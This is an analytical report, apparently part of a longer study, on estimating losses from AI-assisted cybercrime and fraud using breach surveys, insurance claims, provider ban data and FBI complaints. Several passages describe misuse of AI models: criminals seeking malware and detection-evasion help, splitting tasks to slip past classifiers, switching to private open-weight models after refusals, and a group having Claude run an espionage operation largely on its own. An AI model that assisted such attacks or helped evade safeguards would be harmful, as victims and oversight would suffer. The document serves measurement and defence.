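The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducted the study at 602 organisations that had suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. Because every organisation in the sample had a breach, the study can't be used to estimate how often breaches occur. It also included only breaches with roughly 2,600 to 115,000 compromised records, so it misses both the cheap incidents that are common in insurers' files and the most severe breaches.

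IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) describes the previous edition's methods. Researchers chose organisations by judgement, not at random, and did not test whether those that declined to take part had different costs. IBM thinks the sample over-represented organisations with more mature security programmes. Interviewees marked their estimates on a number line, and the total cost included an extrapolated value for lost customers. IBM acknowledges that margins of error and confidence intervals cannot be applied to the results.

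The study collects its data through interviews, so its AI figures depend on what victims' staff knew or believed. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) reports that 45% of the AI-driven attacks involved deepfake impersonation, 19% AI-enabled malware and 19% AI-generated phishing. Victims can sometimes recognise a deepfake once the real executive denies having called, but they seldom know whether AI wrote an email.

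This also explains how IBM can find AI in a quarter of malicious breaches even though Resilience finds no AI losses. IBM's category includes deepfakes and phishing, while Resilience mostly looks for attacks that would be impossible without AI. The voice-clone fraud would fit IBM's definition but not Resilience's list.

In *AI-powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), IBM attributes the $1 million difference to AI, reasoning that faster attacks leave less time to respond. That may be right, but the comparison can't establish it. The comparison also understates the gap between AI-driven breaches and others, because the $4.99 million average includes both. If AI-driven breaches were a fifth of all breaches in the study, the others would average $4.74 million and the gap would be nearly $1.3 million.

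The mix of victims could also produce a gap, even if AI made no difference to the cost of any breach. American breaches cost $11.5 million on average, and 11% of the organisations in the 2025 edition were American. If that share was the same in 2026, breaches elsewhere averaged about $4.2 million. If 25% of AI-driven breaches were American, they would cost $1 million more on average than the whole sample. Industry could matter too, since AI-driven attacks were concentrated in finance and energy, and the average financial breach cost $6.3 million. A fairer test would compare AI-driven and other breaches within the same country and industry.

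### Heavy tails

A distribution of losses has a heavy tail if a few extreme events account for much of the total. In Resilience's portfolio for early 2026, extortion made up 5.8% of claims and 73% of losses.

Suppose 99 of 100 claims cost $100,000 each and one costs $50 million. The median is $100,000, but the total is $59.9 million, so the mean is $599,000. That is almost six times the median, and no claim is close to it. An insurer that based its prices on the median would go bankrupt because it would collect too little to cover the $50 million claim.

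Now suppose each claim independently has a 1% chance of costing $50 million and otherwise costs $100,000, so the expected cost per claim is $599,000. A sample of 50 claims has a 61% chance of containing no $50 million loss, in which case its mean is $100,000. If it contains one, the mean is $1.1 million. Neither mean is close to the expected cost, and an analyst who got the lower one couldn't tell from the sample that it was wrong.

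Measuring a change in the mean is harder still. With these losses, an insurer would need about 13,700 claims a year for a 20% rise in severity to equal two standard errors, or nearly 900,000 policies at Coalition's claim frequency. Changes in frequency are much easier to measure. An insurer with about 1,540 claims a year could easily detect a 20% change, although Coalition's actual rise of 3% could be due to chance. Any effect of AI should therefore show up in the number of claims well before it shows up in their average cost.

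At-Bay's fraud data show how much one large theft can change the average. The average theft grew by $40,000 in 2025, while the largest grew from $5.2 million to $9.65 million. At-Bay's recovery figures imply roughly 475 thefts that year, so if the largest had been the same size as in 2024, the average would have been about $9,000 lower. That difference is nearly a quarter of the increase, although At-Bay attributes the increase to attackers getting better at choosing targets and writing messages.

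Extreme-value methods help by estimating how quickly large losses become rarer, so that an analyst can say something about sizes that have not yet occurred. The usual approach is to choose a high threshold, u, and fit a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution to the claims above it:

P(loss > x, given loss > u) = (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale, and ξ measures how heavy the tail is. If ξ is 0.5 or more, the variance is infinite and sample averages stabilize very slowly. If ξ is 1 or more, the mean is also infinite. A real company's losses are finite, so an analyst would cap them, but the average would then depend heavily on the cap.

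Suppose 31 of 1,540 claims (2%) exceed $1 million, and the analyst estimates ξ at 0.8. In the simplest case, where σ = ξu, the formula reduces to (x/u)^(−1/ξ), and the chance that a given claim exceeds $100 million is about 1 in 16,000. But with only 31 large claims, the 95% interval for ξ runs from about 0.52 to 1.08, so the chance could be anywhere from 1 in 350,000 to 1 in 3,600. The method gives a range instead of a falsely precise average, though it can't supply the missing data.

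An analyst should enter a claim that stopped at a $5 million policy limit as "at least $5 million", because treating it as exactly $5 million makes very large losses look rarer than they are. The formula also assumes that losses are independent, which is false when one attack on a supplier produces dozens of claims. Grouping claims by event before fitting the curve avoids counting that attack dozens of times.

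### Dividing incidents by AI usage

The number of policies is the right measure of exposure for an insurer, but it does not show how much people use AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) tries to build an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. Its incident index averages four series: entries in the public AI Incident Database, disclosures by OpenAI, disclosures by Anthropic, and lawsuits over generative AI. Its usage index combines user numbers for Gemini and ChatGPT, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text models process, and companies' spending on model access, which gets double weight.

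From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew 3.77-fold and usage grew 19.26-fold, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell to 19.6% of its 2023 value. To test this result, Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio after removing each series and each pair of series in turn. It still fell in 44 of the 45 versions.

The exception is the version most relevant to misuse, which drops the public database and the lawsuits and keeps only the AI companies' own disclosures, such as banned accounts and reports of child sexual abuse material. In that version, the ratio rises sharply. Trout and colleagues attribute this partly to missing data for 2023, and they are probably right, since the incident index reaches an implausible 145.8. But the main result then relies on the database and the lawsuits, which mix misuse with accidents, copyright disputes and defamation. The improvement is also much smaller in the one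 comparison within a single company. OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 while messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only 12.5%.

Trout and colleagues acknowledge several biases in their data. The public database depends on media coverage, which may fade as AI failures become routine, and they suspect that growing under-reporting is the stronger effect. Companies disclose more when they invest in detection. In the usage data, models that reason at length and Google's use of AI in ordinary searches both inflate the volume of text.

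Each series is scaled to its own starting value, so if counting prevented harms inflates the incident index by a constant proportion, the inflation cancels out. They suggest that this inflation makes the measured improvement conservative, but that would be true only if prevented harms became a larger share of the total.

The true ratio could have stayed level only if the share of incidents that these sources record had fallen by about 80% in two years. That would be a very large drop, so incidents probably grew more slowly than usage. Harm didn't necessarily fall, though, because the incident index nearly quadrupled. A lower rate per message may help an insurer set a price, but a regulator concerned with total harm needs the number of incidents. Trout and colleagues also point out that the ratio doesn't show how losses are distributed, so a few much worse incidents could outweigh the improvement.

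### AI exclusions

In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional clauses, called exclusions, that remove injury and damage related to generative AI from general liability coverage. AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley have sought approval for broader exclusions that would apply to any use of AI, according to At-Bay.

These clauses mainly concern businesses whose own AI products hurt someone, and At-Bay reports that AI exclusions have not yet spread widely to other kinds of insurance. Chubb states that its cyber policies cover AI-related incidents. Claims for AI-assisted cybercrime should therefore be largely unaffected so far. But if similar exclusions were added to cyber policies, the claims record could become badly misleading.

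Suppose an insurer's customers suffer 100 attacks in one year, 20 of them involving AI, and claim for all 100. The next year they suffer 120 attacks, 40 involving AI, but a new clause excludes those 40 from coverage. Claims fall by 20% while attacks rise by 20%. In the claims records, AI-related crime would also appear to have stopped.

Exclusions also change what policyholders report. A victim whose policy excludes AI-related losses has an incentive not to find out whether the attacker used AI. Victims with specific cover for those losses have the opposite incentive.

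Losses can also move between types of policy. At-Bay says crime insurance covered most payment fraud until the fraud moved to email, after which the claims fell under cyber policies. That change would have raised the frequency of cyber claims even if criminals had stolen no more than before.

Analysts can reduce these distortions by comparing only policies whose wording stayed the same and by counting refused claims as well as paid ones. Both methods require insurers' private files, because their published reports don't separate claims by policy wording or count refused claims.

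## Using abuse reports from AI providers

AI providers can see what a criminal asked a model to do. They seldom learn whether anyone lost money, and insurers, who know what an attack cost, rarely know whether the attacker used AI. Providers' abuse reports are therefore more useful for working out where AI helps criminals than how much harm it adds.

### How an account becomes a statistic

Most abuse data begins with classifiers, automated systems that check how people use a model for signs of prohibited activity. Investigators review some of the accounts that the classifiers flag, the provider bans those it judges malicious, and a few cases appear in a public report. Google says it protects its Gemini models in a similar way, by using classifiers, building protections into the models and disabling malicious accounts. Some investigations start with an outside tip. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal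 Scam Operation* (2026) concerns a Cambodian network that the company began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp.

Human review matters because criminals are rare among users. Suppose 10,000 of a provider's 100 million accounts belong to criminals, and a classifier flags 90% of those along with 0.1% of all the others. It flags 9,000 criminal accounts and about 100,000 innocent ones, so only about 8% of the flagged accounts are malicious. Investigators have to find the 9,000 among the 109,000, so the number of bans depends on how many investigators the provider employs as well as on how many criminals there are. A company that doubled its team could report twice as many bans in a year when misuse had not changed.

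The number of banned accounts doesn't measure the number of criminals, because one person can open a new account after each ban and several gang members can share a login.

### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, June 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. It summarized what each account had done and matched the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' methods that also underlies the ransomware model, producing 13,873 observations.

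The 832 accounts are only some of those that Anthropic banned in that period. The team chose them because it had enough detail about their activity for the matching, which favours people who used Claude a lot before Anthropic caught them. Someone banned after a first malicious request would leave little to match. The typical account in the study used Claude for 16 different techniques, probably more than the typical banned account did. Of the 832 accounts, 80% used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but the selection may have inflated that share because an agent's work leaves a longer record than a short chat.

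The study is most useful for showing which parts of an attack criminals want help with. About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop malware or other tools, and 84% used it for help avoiding detection. Only 6.5% used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. These figures suggest which of the nine steps in the ransomware baseline deserve most attention. The baseline gives a gang a 0.50 chance of running its malicious code without being stopped, and help with avoiding detection would affect that probability. If AI raised it to 0.60, successful attacks would rise by 20%. But the study doesn't provide a way to estimate any increase, because a request for help doesn't show whether the help worked.

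### What the risk score measures

Guru and colleagues gave each account a score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts:

| Part of the score | Points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, links to known threats, attempts to evade detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | The model's capacity to enable the requested harm, and use through a programming interface or coding agent |
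| Impact | 0–30 | Scores from Anthropic's safety classifiers, and investigators' view of the actual or potential consequences |

The total places an account in a low, medium, high or critical tier. Some of the inputs are model judgments, since Claude grades the technical skill.

Risk formulas in security usually multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack that lacks one of them fails. Guru and colleagues add them so that an account still stands out when one is missing or unclear. Someone who has built working malware but has no known victim might get 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 0 for impact. Adding gives 60, which is more sensible than a product of zero for deciding which accounts an investigator should look at first. But Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed, so it can't serve as a probability in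 a harm estimate. An account that scores 80 is not twice as likely to hurt someone as one that scores 40.

### The rise from 33% to 56%

The share of accounts rated medium or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. This rise of nearly 23 percentage points is too large to be due to chance, which would produce a difference of about 7 points at most if the two halves contained similar numbers of accounts.

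The scores may have risen much less than the shares, because a small increase in scores can push many accounts over a cut-off at once. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, adding 6 points to every score would produce the whole rise. For comparison, accounts that used Claude to move through a victim's network scored 10.5 points more on average than accounts that did not.

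Guru and colleagues concede that improved detection may have contributed to the rise in scores. It could have caught more careful criminals or recorded more of what each one did. It could also have raised scores directly, because the impact part includes scores from Anthropic's own classifiers, and a more sensitive classifier could rate the same behaviour higher. The models also changed during the year, and the vulnerability part depends on what a model can do. If a criminal made the same request in April and in December, and the December model was better at fulfilling it, the score should go up even though the criminal had not changed. That increase would at least reflect a real increase in uplift.

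The authors' main argument for a real change is that people asked for different things. Requests for help with finding accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and requests about automatically copying data out rose by 6.2%, while tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. The authors rightly say that these shifts point towards live attacks, but the shifts are small compared with the two-thirds increase in the share rated medium or higher, and the median number of techniques stayed at 16. Criminals probably did move towards riskier uses, but the jump to 56% is a poor measure of the size of that move.

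Guru and colleagues also write that the number of people using AI for cyber operations is growing. That may well be true, but accounts chosen for their level of detail can't show it.

### Why Verizon's figure sounds so different

Verizon's 2026 breach report analyzes 793 accounts that Anthropic acted against between March 2025 and February 2026. It reports that fewer than 1% of them (at most seven) were rated high or critical. From this figure alone, a reader would conclude that AI-assisted attackers are mostly not very dangerous, which is the opposite of what they would conclude from the 56% alone.

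The two figures describe nearly the same accounts. Anthropic gave Verizon 11 months of data and later extended it to 12 for its own study, which presumably explains the other 39 accounts. Both statements can be true because Anthropic's figure groups the medium tier with high and critical, while Verizon's groups it with low. Guru and colleagues add that most accounts in the second half of the year were rated medium. If more than 50% were medium and 56% were medium or higher, no more than about 6% were high or critical, so the rise was mostly a move from low to medium.

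This reconciliation assumes that both reports use the same ratings, which is likely but not certain. Verizon describes a rating based on signals such as the number of times an account triggered detection, technical skill and the platform used, but it does not name Anthropic's score. Skill and platform are also in Anthropic's published score. The number of detections does not appear there under that name, although classifier results feed into the impact part. Verizon may have used an earlier version with different cut-offs, so some accounts it rated medium could be rated differently in the later study. An analyst should not subtract one report's percentages from the other's until Anthropic confirms that the ratings match.

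Even correct tiers would be a poor guide to total harm, because one attacker can do more damage than hundreds of others. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group that broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The group scored 100 and used 30 techniques, but dozens of accounts rated medium each used about as many. Unlike them, it had Claude carry out much of the operation on its own. ATT&CK has no entry for that, so counting techniques would have missed the most serious case Anthropic had seen.

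### Testing AI use against breaches

If AI makes a kind of attack more successful, more victims should eventually report that kind of attack. Verizon could check this because it had both Anthropic's accounts and its own breach records. It found that phishing made up 44% of the techniques people had sought AI help with for getting into an organisation, and exploiting software flaws made up 32%.

But phishing's share of breaches was 16%, the same as the year before, and has barely changed for several years. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against the organisations in its data. Pretexting was also roughly level, so there is no sign that criminals switched from emails to persuasive phone calls.

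This is the best available test of whether AI misuse leads to more harm, and it is evidence that AI has not transformed phishing against companies. Microsoft (2026) links AI to a 450% increase in click-through rates, the proportion of recipients who follow a link. If that increase applied to all phishing, and clicks led to breaches as often as before, phishing's share of breaches would have risen from 16% to about half. Since that didn't happen, either few phishing emails get such a boost or most of the extra clicks don't lead to breaches.

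But the test can only detect a large effect. Suppose AI doubles the success rate of the phishing attacks that use it, and nothing else changes. If a fifth of phishing attacks use AI, phishing's share of breaches rises from 16% to 18.6%, which Verizon would probably notice. If one in twenty does, the share rises to 16.7%, which is within the report's margin of random error.

Phishing's share of breaches, like ransomware's, can stay constant while the number of breaches rises. Verizon's data can therefore show whether AI helps phishing more than it helps other methods, but not whether it helps them all.

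Several other explanations are plausible:

- Criminals may use AI to save time. A gang that writes its emails in one hour instead of five has lower costs, but it may send the same number of emails to the same companies.
- Better-written emails may not remove the main obstacle. Verizon suggests that AI gives less experienced groups better English without making them good enough to succeed more often.
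- Defences may have improved as fast as the emails did, in which case AI has raised the cost of protection and left the number of breaches unchanged.
- The records cover different periods. The breaches end in October 2025 and the accounts run to February 2026, so a third of the AI use happened after the last breach in the data.
- The extra victims may be individuals, and Verizon does not count fraud against individuals.

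The last explanation is a reason not to be reassured by the flat 16%, because most of the losses that Americans report to the FBI come from fraud. A scammer who talks to a victim for weeks in a language the scammer doesn't speak has far more use for a language model than someone who needs one convincing email. If AI is increasing harm through deception, the victims are most likely individuals, and breach data would not show the increase.

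Software flaws look like the reverse case. They made up 32% of the AI-assisted entry techniques and 31% of breaches, and their share of breaches rose sharply. The two percentages are close only by coincidence, since the first is based on requests and the second on breaches. Slower patching and Verizon's bulk data collection could also explain the rise.

Verizon also checked whether AI was giving criminals unusual abilities. For each technique in the Anthropic data, it counted the known malicious programs that already used that technique. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known program or none. So far, AI seems mostly to help people do familiar things faster or with less skill. But the check can't detect a wholly new technique, because the catalogue contains only known ones.

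### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft report

Other providers publish different kinds of evidence, and their figures can't be added to Anthropic's.

| Provider | What its reports contain | Main gap for a harm estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Techniques and risk scores for selected banned accounts | Whether the attacks succeeded |
| OpenAI | Accounts of individual operations | How typical the chosen operations are |
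| Google | Findings from Gemini, breach investigations and its own research | A single population from which to calculate a rate |
| Microsoft | Large counts of attacks detected or blocked | Which attacks used AI, and what the successful ones cost |

OpenAI's case studies come closest to describing losses. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes a fake dating service that targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers' own messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. At $1,000 to $10,000 a day, that would be roughly $0.4 million to $3.7 million a year. OpenAI could not verify the claims, and scammers may exaggerate to impress their bosses. OpenAI estimated that the network it found through WhatsApp may have had hundreds of targets, and gave the total loss as unknown.

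Even small details need checking before they go into an estimate. In the dating case, OpenAI converts a demand for 20.5 million rupiah into $12,000, but the demand was worth about $1,200 at the exchange rate of the time.

The February report also offers evidence on whether AI changed the outcome. Some AI-generated posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none, and OpenAI concluded that the popularity of the accounts posting them mattered more than the use of AI. In the dating scam, paid advertisements seem to have brought in many of the targets. An estimate that attributed all the losses from such operations to AI would be much too high.

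OpenAI's later reports concentrate on political influence. In June, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of accounts, and in October, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described one Russian and one Iranian operation. This does not mean that fraud became less common over the year, because OpenAI chooses which cases to write about, and those cases are not a representative sample of misuse.

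Google can see misuse beyond its own models because it also investigates break-ins. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on its Mandiant investigators as well as on Gemini, and a newer edition also covers misuse of other companies' tools. In May, Google announced the first case in which it believed an attacker had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. The attacker had planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented that. Such a case would leave little or no trace in victims' records, but it matters for estimating how often serious attempts occur.

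Microsoft reports much larger numbers. According to SC Media, it counted about 10.7 million emails in the first quarter of 2026 that were meant to trick businesses into sending money or sensitive information. More than four in five were generic openers such as "Are you at your desk?", which nobody needs a language model to write. AI could still help with the conversation that follows, but the count covers only the first email. Microsoft also said it had stopped $4 billion in fraud attempts in a year, but criminals did not get that money, so it does not belong in a total of losses.

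Counts of attacks can also depend on a single criminal business. At its peak, Tycoon2FA, a subscription service for phishing, accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts that Microsoft blocked. If police shut down a service that large, phishing could fall by half in a month, and the drop would hide any effect of AI.

### Rates, missing users and incentives

Calculating a ban rate requires the number of bans and a measure of exposure, such as the number of active accounts. The 832 accounts can't be used even as the number of bans, because they are a selection from an unstated total. Providers have both figures, and there are proposals for sharing them.

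The rate would still leave out everyone the provider failed to catch, and those people probably differ from the ones it caught. A careful criminal can split a task into innocent-looking pieces or pose as a security researcher, so ban data may over-represent careless criminals. This makes the low share of high-risk accounts less reassuring, since the most capable attackers are the most likely to avoid detection.

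Criminals can also switch to open-weight models, whose developers have published the trained parameters, and run them privately without sending logs to a provider. If stricter safeguards drove half of a provider's criminal users to such models, its bans might halve while the amount of misuse stayed the same.

OpenAI's February report contains a case of this kind. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later returned to have it edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The wider effort ran AI models, especially Chinese models, on its own machines. In a tally of refusals, this case would have been counted as a success, and OpenAI learned otherwise only because the user came back.

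When estimating the uplift from one company's model, an analyst should therefore ask what the criminal would have used instead. If a free model would have done the job almost as well, access to the company's model added little harm, and banning the account prevents little. The harm from the misuse still belongs in an estimate for AI as a whole.

Providers' interests affect what they publish, too. A company that reports many bans looks vigilant, but it also reveals that criminals use its products. It may withhold details for good reasons, such as to protect privacy or avoid teaching criminals how it caught them. It can also choose to publicise cases that suit it. One of the two groups in OpenAI's June report spread claims that data centres were raising families' electricity bills, an argument that could hinder OpenAI's plans. The operation may have been as OpenAI described it, but the company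 had more reason to publicise that case than a routine fraud. Microsoft sells security products, so it has an obvious interest in reporting large numbers of blocked attacks. An outsider can't correct for these incentives without access to the cases that the companies left out.

### Reports of AI-related sexual abuse imagery

When online services become aware of apparent child sexual abuse material, American law requires them to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the national clearinghouse. One might expect this legal duty to produce much better statistics than voluntary reporting does.

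NCMEC received about 4,700 reports related to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. The roughly fifteenfold increase in 2025 is a poor measure of growth in misuse. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority of that year's reports came from Amazon, which had found the material while scanning data it had gathered to train AI models.

Those reports concern real abuse, but they are not evidence that anyone used AI to commit it. Amazon had collected the images from outside sources and said it removed them before training. It also said it had deliberately set its scans to over-report, so some of the matches were false. NCMEC said Amazon's reports lacked the information about where the images came from that investigators would need to act.

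The public figures don't show whether reports from companies other than Amazon rose or fell. If the total was exactly one million and Amazon sent 90% of the reports, the other companies sent 100,000, which is about 50% more than the 2024 total. If Amazon sent 95%, they sent 50,000, which is 25% less. Either share fits the phrase "vast majority".

An analyst who wants to measure misuse should set aside reports from scans of training data, then sort the rest by what the user did. Uploading an existing abuse photograph to a chatbot is a crime, but AI may have added nothing to the harm, whereas using a model to turn a classmate's photograph into a sexual image creates a new victim. A count of these reports misses AI-made images that a social media company reports without recognising them as AI-made, and images that people create on their own computers and never upload.

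## Correcting for unreported incidents and uncertain AI involvement

To estimate the harm AI adds from incident reports, an analyst needs to know how many incidents went unreported, how often criminals used AI, and how often AI changed the outcome. Suppose victims of one type of fraud report $1 billion in losses, which is a quarter of the true total of $4 billion. If criminals used AI in frauds that account for 30% of that total, AI was involved in $1.2 billion of losses. If a third of that $1.2 billion would not have been lost without AI, then AI added $400 million, an uplift of about 11% over the $3.6 billion baseline.

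In this example, a headline about "AI fraud" might give a figure of $300 million (30% of reported losses) or $1.2 billion, but neither figure measures the harm that AI added.

### The FBI's first AI category

The FBI's complaint centre labelled 22,364 complaints (2.2% of the total) as "AI related" in 2025, with losses of $893 million (4.3% of the total). The label means only that the complaint refers to AI, and nobody has to establish that the criminal used it.

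The label can therefore be wrong in either direction. An investor who loses his savings to a website selling an "AI trading bot" will probably mention AI, although the bot may not exist and the scammers may have written every message themselves. A victim of an AI-written email seldom knows that AI was used, and so is unlikely to mention it.

SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". The FBI also suggests the figure is too low, saying that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. The true figure is probably higher, but $893 million would be a floor only if no complaint wrongly mentioned AI.

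The label's frequency varies a great deal by type of crime:

| Crime type | Complaints that mention AI | Share of complaints of that type | Share of losses of that type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Harassment and stalking | 763 | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
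| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Ransomware | 16 | 0.4% | 0% |

This ranking seems to reflect where victims can see AI more than where criminals use it. Phishing was the technique Anthropic's banned users most often sought help with when trying to get into organisations, yet almost nobody who complains of phishing mentions AI. Victims of investment fraud, by contrast, may have watched a fake video of a celebrity or heard a sales pitch about AI. Age may matter too. Complainants aged 60 or over mentioned AI in 1.6% of cases, compared with 2.7% for those aged 17 or under. Criminals may use AI more against the young, or the young may be better at spotting it.

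The AI category's share of losses is nearly twice its share of complaints. This is weak evidence that AI makes crimes more expensive, because investment fraud explains almost all of the difference. It accounts for 71% of the category's losses and is costly with or without AI. Outside investment fraud, the average loss was $14,500 for complaints that mention AI and $13,100 for all complaints.

The breakdown by crime type is also incomplete. The listed types add up to only 13,496 of the 22,364 AI complaints, which leaves out 40%, even though the FBI says the AI label becomes available only after someone has selected a crime type. The equivalent gap among all complaints is 24%. The missing AI complaints have less effect on the dollar total, since they involve about $95 million.

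Epidemiologists have a formula for this kind of problem, which they use when a medical test makes mistakes. Let p be the true share of complaints in which the criminal used AI, s the chance that such a complaint mentions AI, and f the chance that any other complaint does. Then:

observed share = s × p + f × (1 − p)

p = (observed share − f) ÷ (s − f)

If a fifth of the victims of AI-assisted crime mention AI and nobody else does, the observed 2.2% mention rate implies a true share of 11%. If 2% of other victims also mention it, the true share falls to 1.1%. This small false-mention rate cuts the estimate by a factor of about ten because crimes without AI far outnumber those with it in this example.

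Nobody has published values for s and f, but investigators could estimate them. For f, they could follow up a random sample of 400 labelled complaints, which would show what share really involved AI to within about five percentage points. Estimating s is harder because it requires cases in which police know the criminals' methods from another source. For example, if police raided a scam compound and found its AI accounts, they could look up its victims' complaints and count how many mentioned AI.

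### How a working paper arrived at 80%

In April 2025, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) gave a much larger figure, stating that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks. Two of its authors work at MIT's business school and two at Safe Security, a company that sells AI tools for managing cyber risk. They linked 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled" gangs.

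The paper lists eight gangs as users of AI. Their attacks add up to exactly 2,272, including 815 by LockBit, so the method counted every attack by a listed gang as AI-driven. A gang that used a chatbot once to translate a ransom note would therefore have all its attacks for the year counted as AI-driven.

The denominator is also wrong. The paper presents 2,811 as the total number of recorded ransomware events, but this is the sum of the 2024 attacks by the ten gangs in another of its tables (the original eight plus Play and Medusa), so it omits attacks by all other gangs. The 80.83% is therefore the eight gangs' share of attacks by those ten. If the remaining gangs had carried out another 2,811 attacks between them, the share would have been 40%. The second table also describes all ten gangs as associated with AI, and on that basis the share should have been 100%.

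The evidence for the labels was weak. For four of the eight gangs, which account for three-quarters of the 2,272 attacks, the paper cites CISA advisories. None of those advisories mentions AI, according to *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025). For Akira, the paper cites a web article predicting that the gang would launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, which could not support a count for 2024. The paper also gives WannaCry, from 2017, as an example of an AI-powered attack.

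After security researchers ridiculed the paper in October 2025, MIT Sloan took it down and posted a note that it was being updated, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Siegel replied that its main points were that ransomware gangs are using AI more and that "we should find a way to measure it", and he is certainly right about the second.

The critics' evidence also has limits. Gooding quotes the researcher Kevin Beaumont and others as saying they had never seen an "AI ransomware" incident. But investigators work from what attackers left on the victim's network, so they don't see the attackers' conversations with a chatbot, and malware that a model helped to write may look like any other malware. Anthropic's study of banned accounts was not limited to ransomware gangs, but it shows that criminals use models in this way.

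The 80% figure for ransomware depends on a gang's reputation, and the 0.4% figure from complaints to the FBI depends on how victims worded them, so neither is an estimate of how many attacks involved AI.

### Whether AI changed the outcome

Two analysts could study the same break-ins and report that AI was involved in all or none of them, depending on how they define AI use. In a case study of attacks on large financial firms, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted any use of AI in support of an attack. They then assumed that such use is effectively universal in sophisticated attacks on the sector. That may well be true, but with so broad a definition, the number of AI-enabled attacks is the same as the number of these attacks. Resilience used a much narrower definition and found no AI losses.

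The more useful quantity is the fraction of AI-assisted harm that would not have happened otherwise. Let R be the harm that a group of criminals causes with AI, divided by the harm they would have caused without it. Then:

fraction due to AI = (R − 1) ÷ R

If AI raises the success rate of an attack from 2% to 3% and changes nothing else, R is 1.5, so AI is responsible for a third of the harm from those attacks. If AI also lets criminals make twice as many attempts, R is 3 and the fraction is two-thirds. For a crime that was impossible without AI, the fraction is 1.

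If all the FBI's labels were correct, AI would have added $298 million of the $893 million at an R of 1.5, and about $43 million at an R of 1.05.

R has to come from comparisons, such as trials with and without AI or Verizon's check on phishing's share of breaches, because incident records contain only what happened. An investigator can sometimes make a reasonable judgment about a single case. The finance chief who wired money after hearing his chief executive's cloned voice would probably not have done so for a stranger. A gang that had a model correct the grammar in its ransom note would probably have collected the ransom anyway. Most cases are less clear, and an analyst should record them as "AI used, effect unknown" instead of guessing whether AI changed the outcome.

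### Public databases of AI incidents

Several public databases collect AI incidents of all kinds, mostly from the news. The AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues examined it. Volunteers submit articles, and human editors decide which describe an incident. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards", meaning events that could plausibly have led to harm. It uses language models to sort groups of articles from a news service. A third database, AIAAIC, also collects controversies about AI, so an entry need not describe any harm.

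All three include accidents and other events that are not misuse. An analyst has to remove these before counting anything, and then consider what is missing. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass to enter such a database. A fraud that relies on an AI-written email could fail at any of them:

| Filter | What has to happen | How the fraud could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the harm | The company never discovers that the invoice was false |
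| Attribution | Someone recognises AI's role | The email looks like one that a person wrote |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | The company deletes the mailbox |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | The company keeps quiet to protect its reputation |
| Capture | The database finds the report | Only a small local newspaper covers the case |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | The article describes a trend in fraud and no particular event |

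The losses compound because each filter removes some of the events that passed the one before. If each of the six filters passes 80% of the events that reach it, the database contains 0.8⁶, or 26%, of all events. If each passes 50%, it contains 1.6%.

The weakest filter can matter more than the other five together. If 95% of events pass each of five filters but only 2% pass attribution, the database contains just 1.5% of events. Better news coverage would hardly help, since the share could not rise above 2% even if the other five filters were perfect. AI-written text is probably close to this case.

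Filters also distort comparisons between crimes. Suppose criminals commit 10,000 frauds with celebrity deepfakes and 10,000 with AI-written emails in the same year. If the deepfakes pass each filter 80% of the time and the emails 50%, the database will contain about 2,600 deepfake frauds and 160 email frauds. Anyone setting priorities from those counts would think deepfake frauds were about 17 times as common. Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to over-represent dramatic, novel and obviously AI-related harm to English-speaking victims, and to miss harm that is slow or spread thinly over many people.

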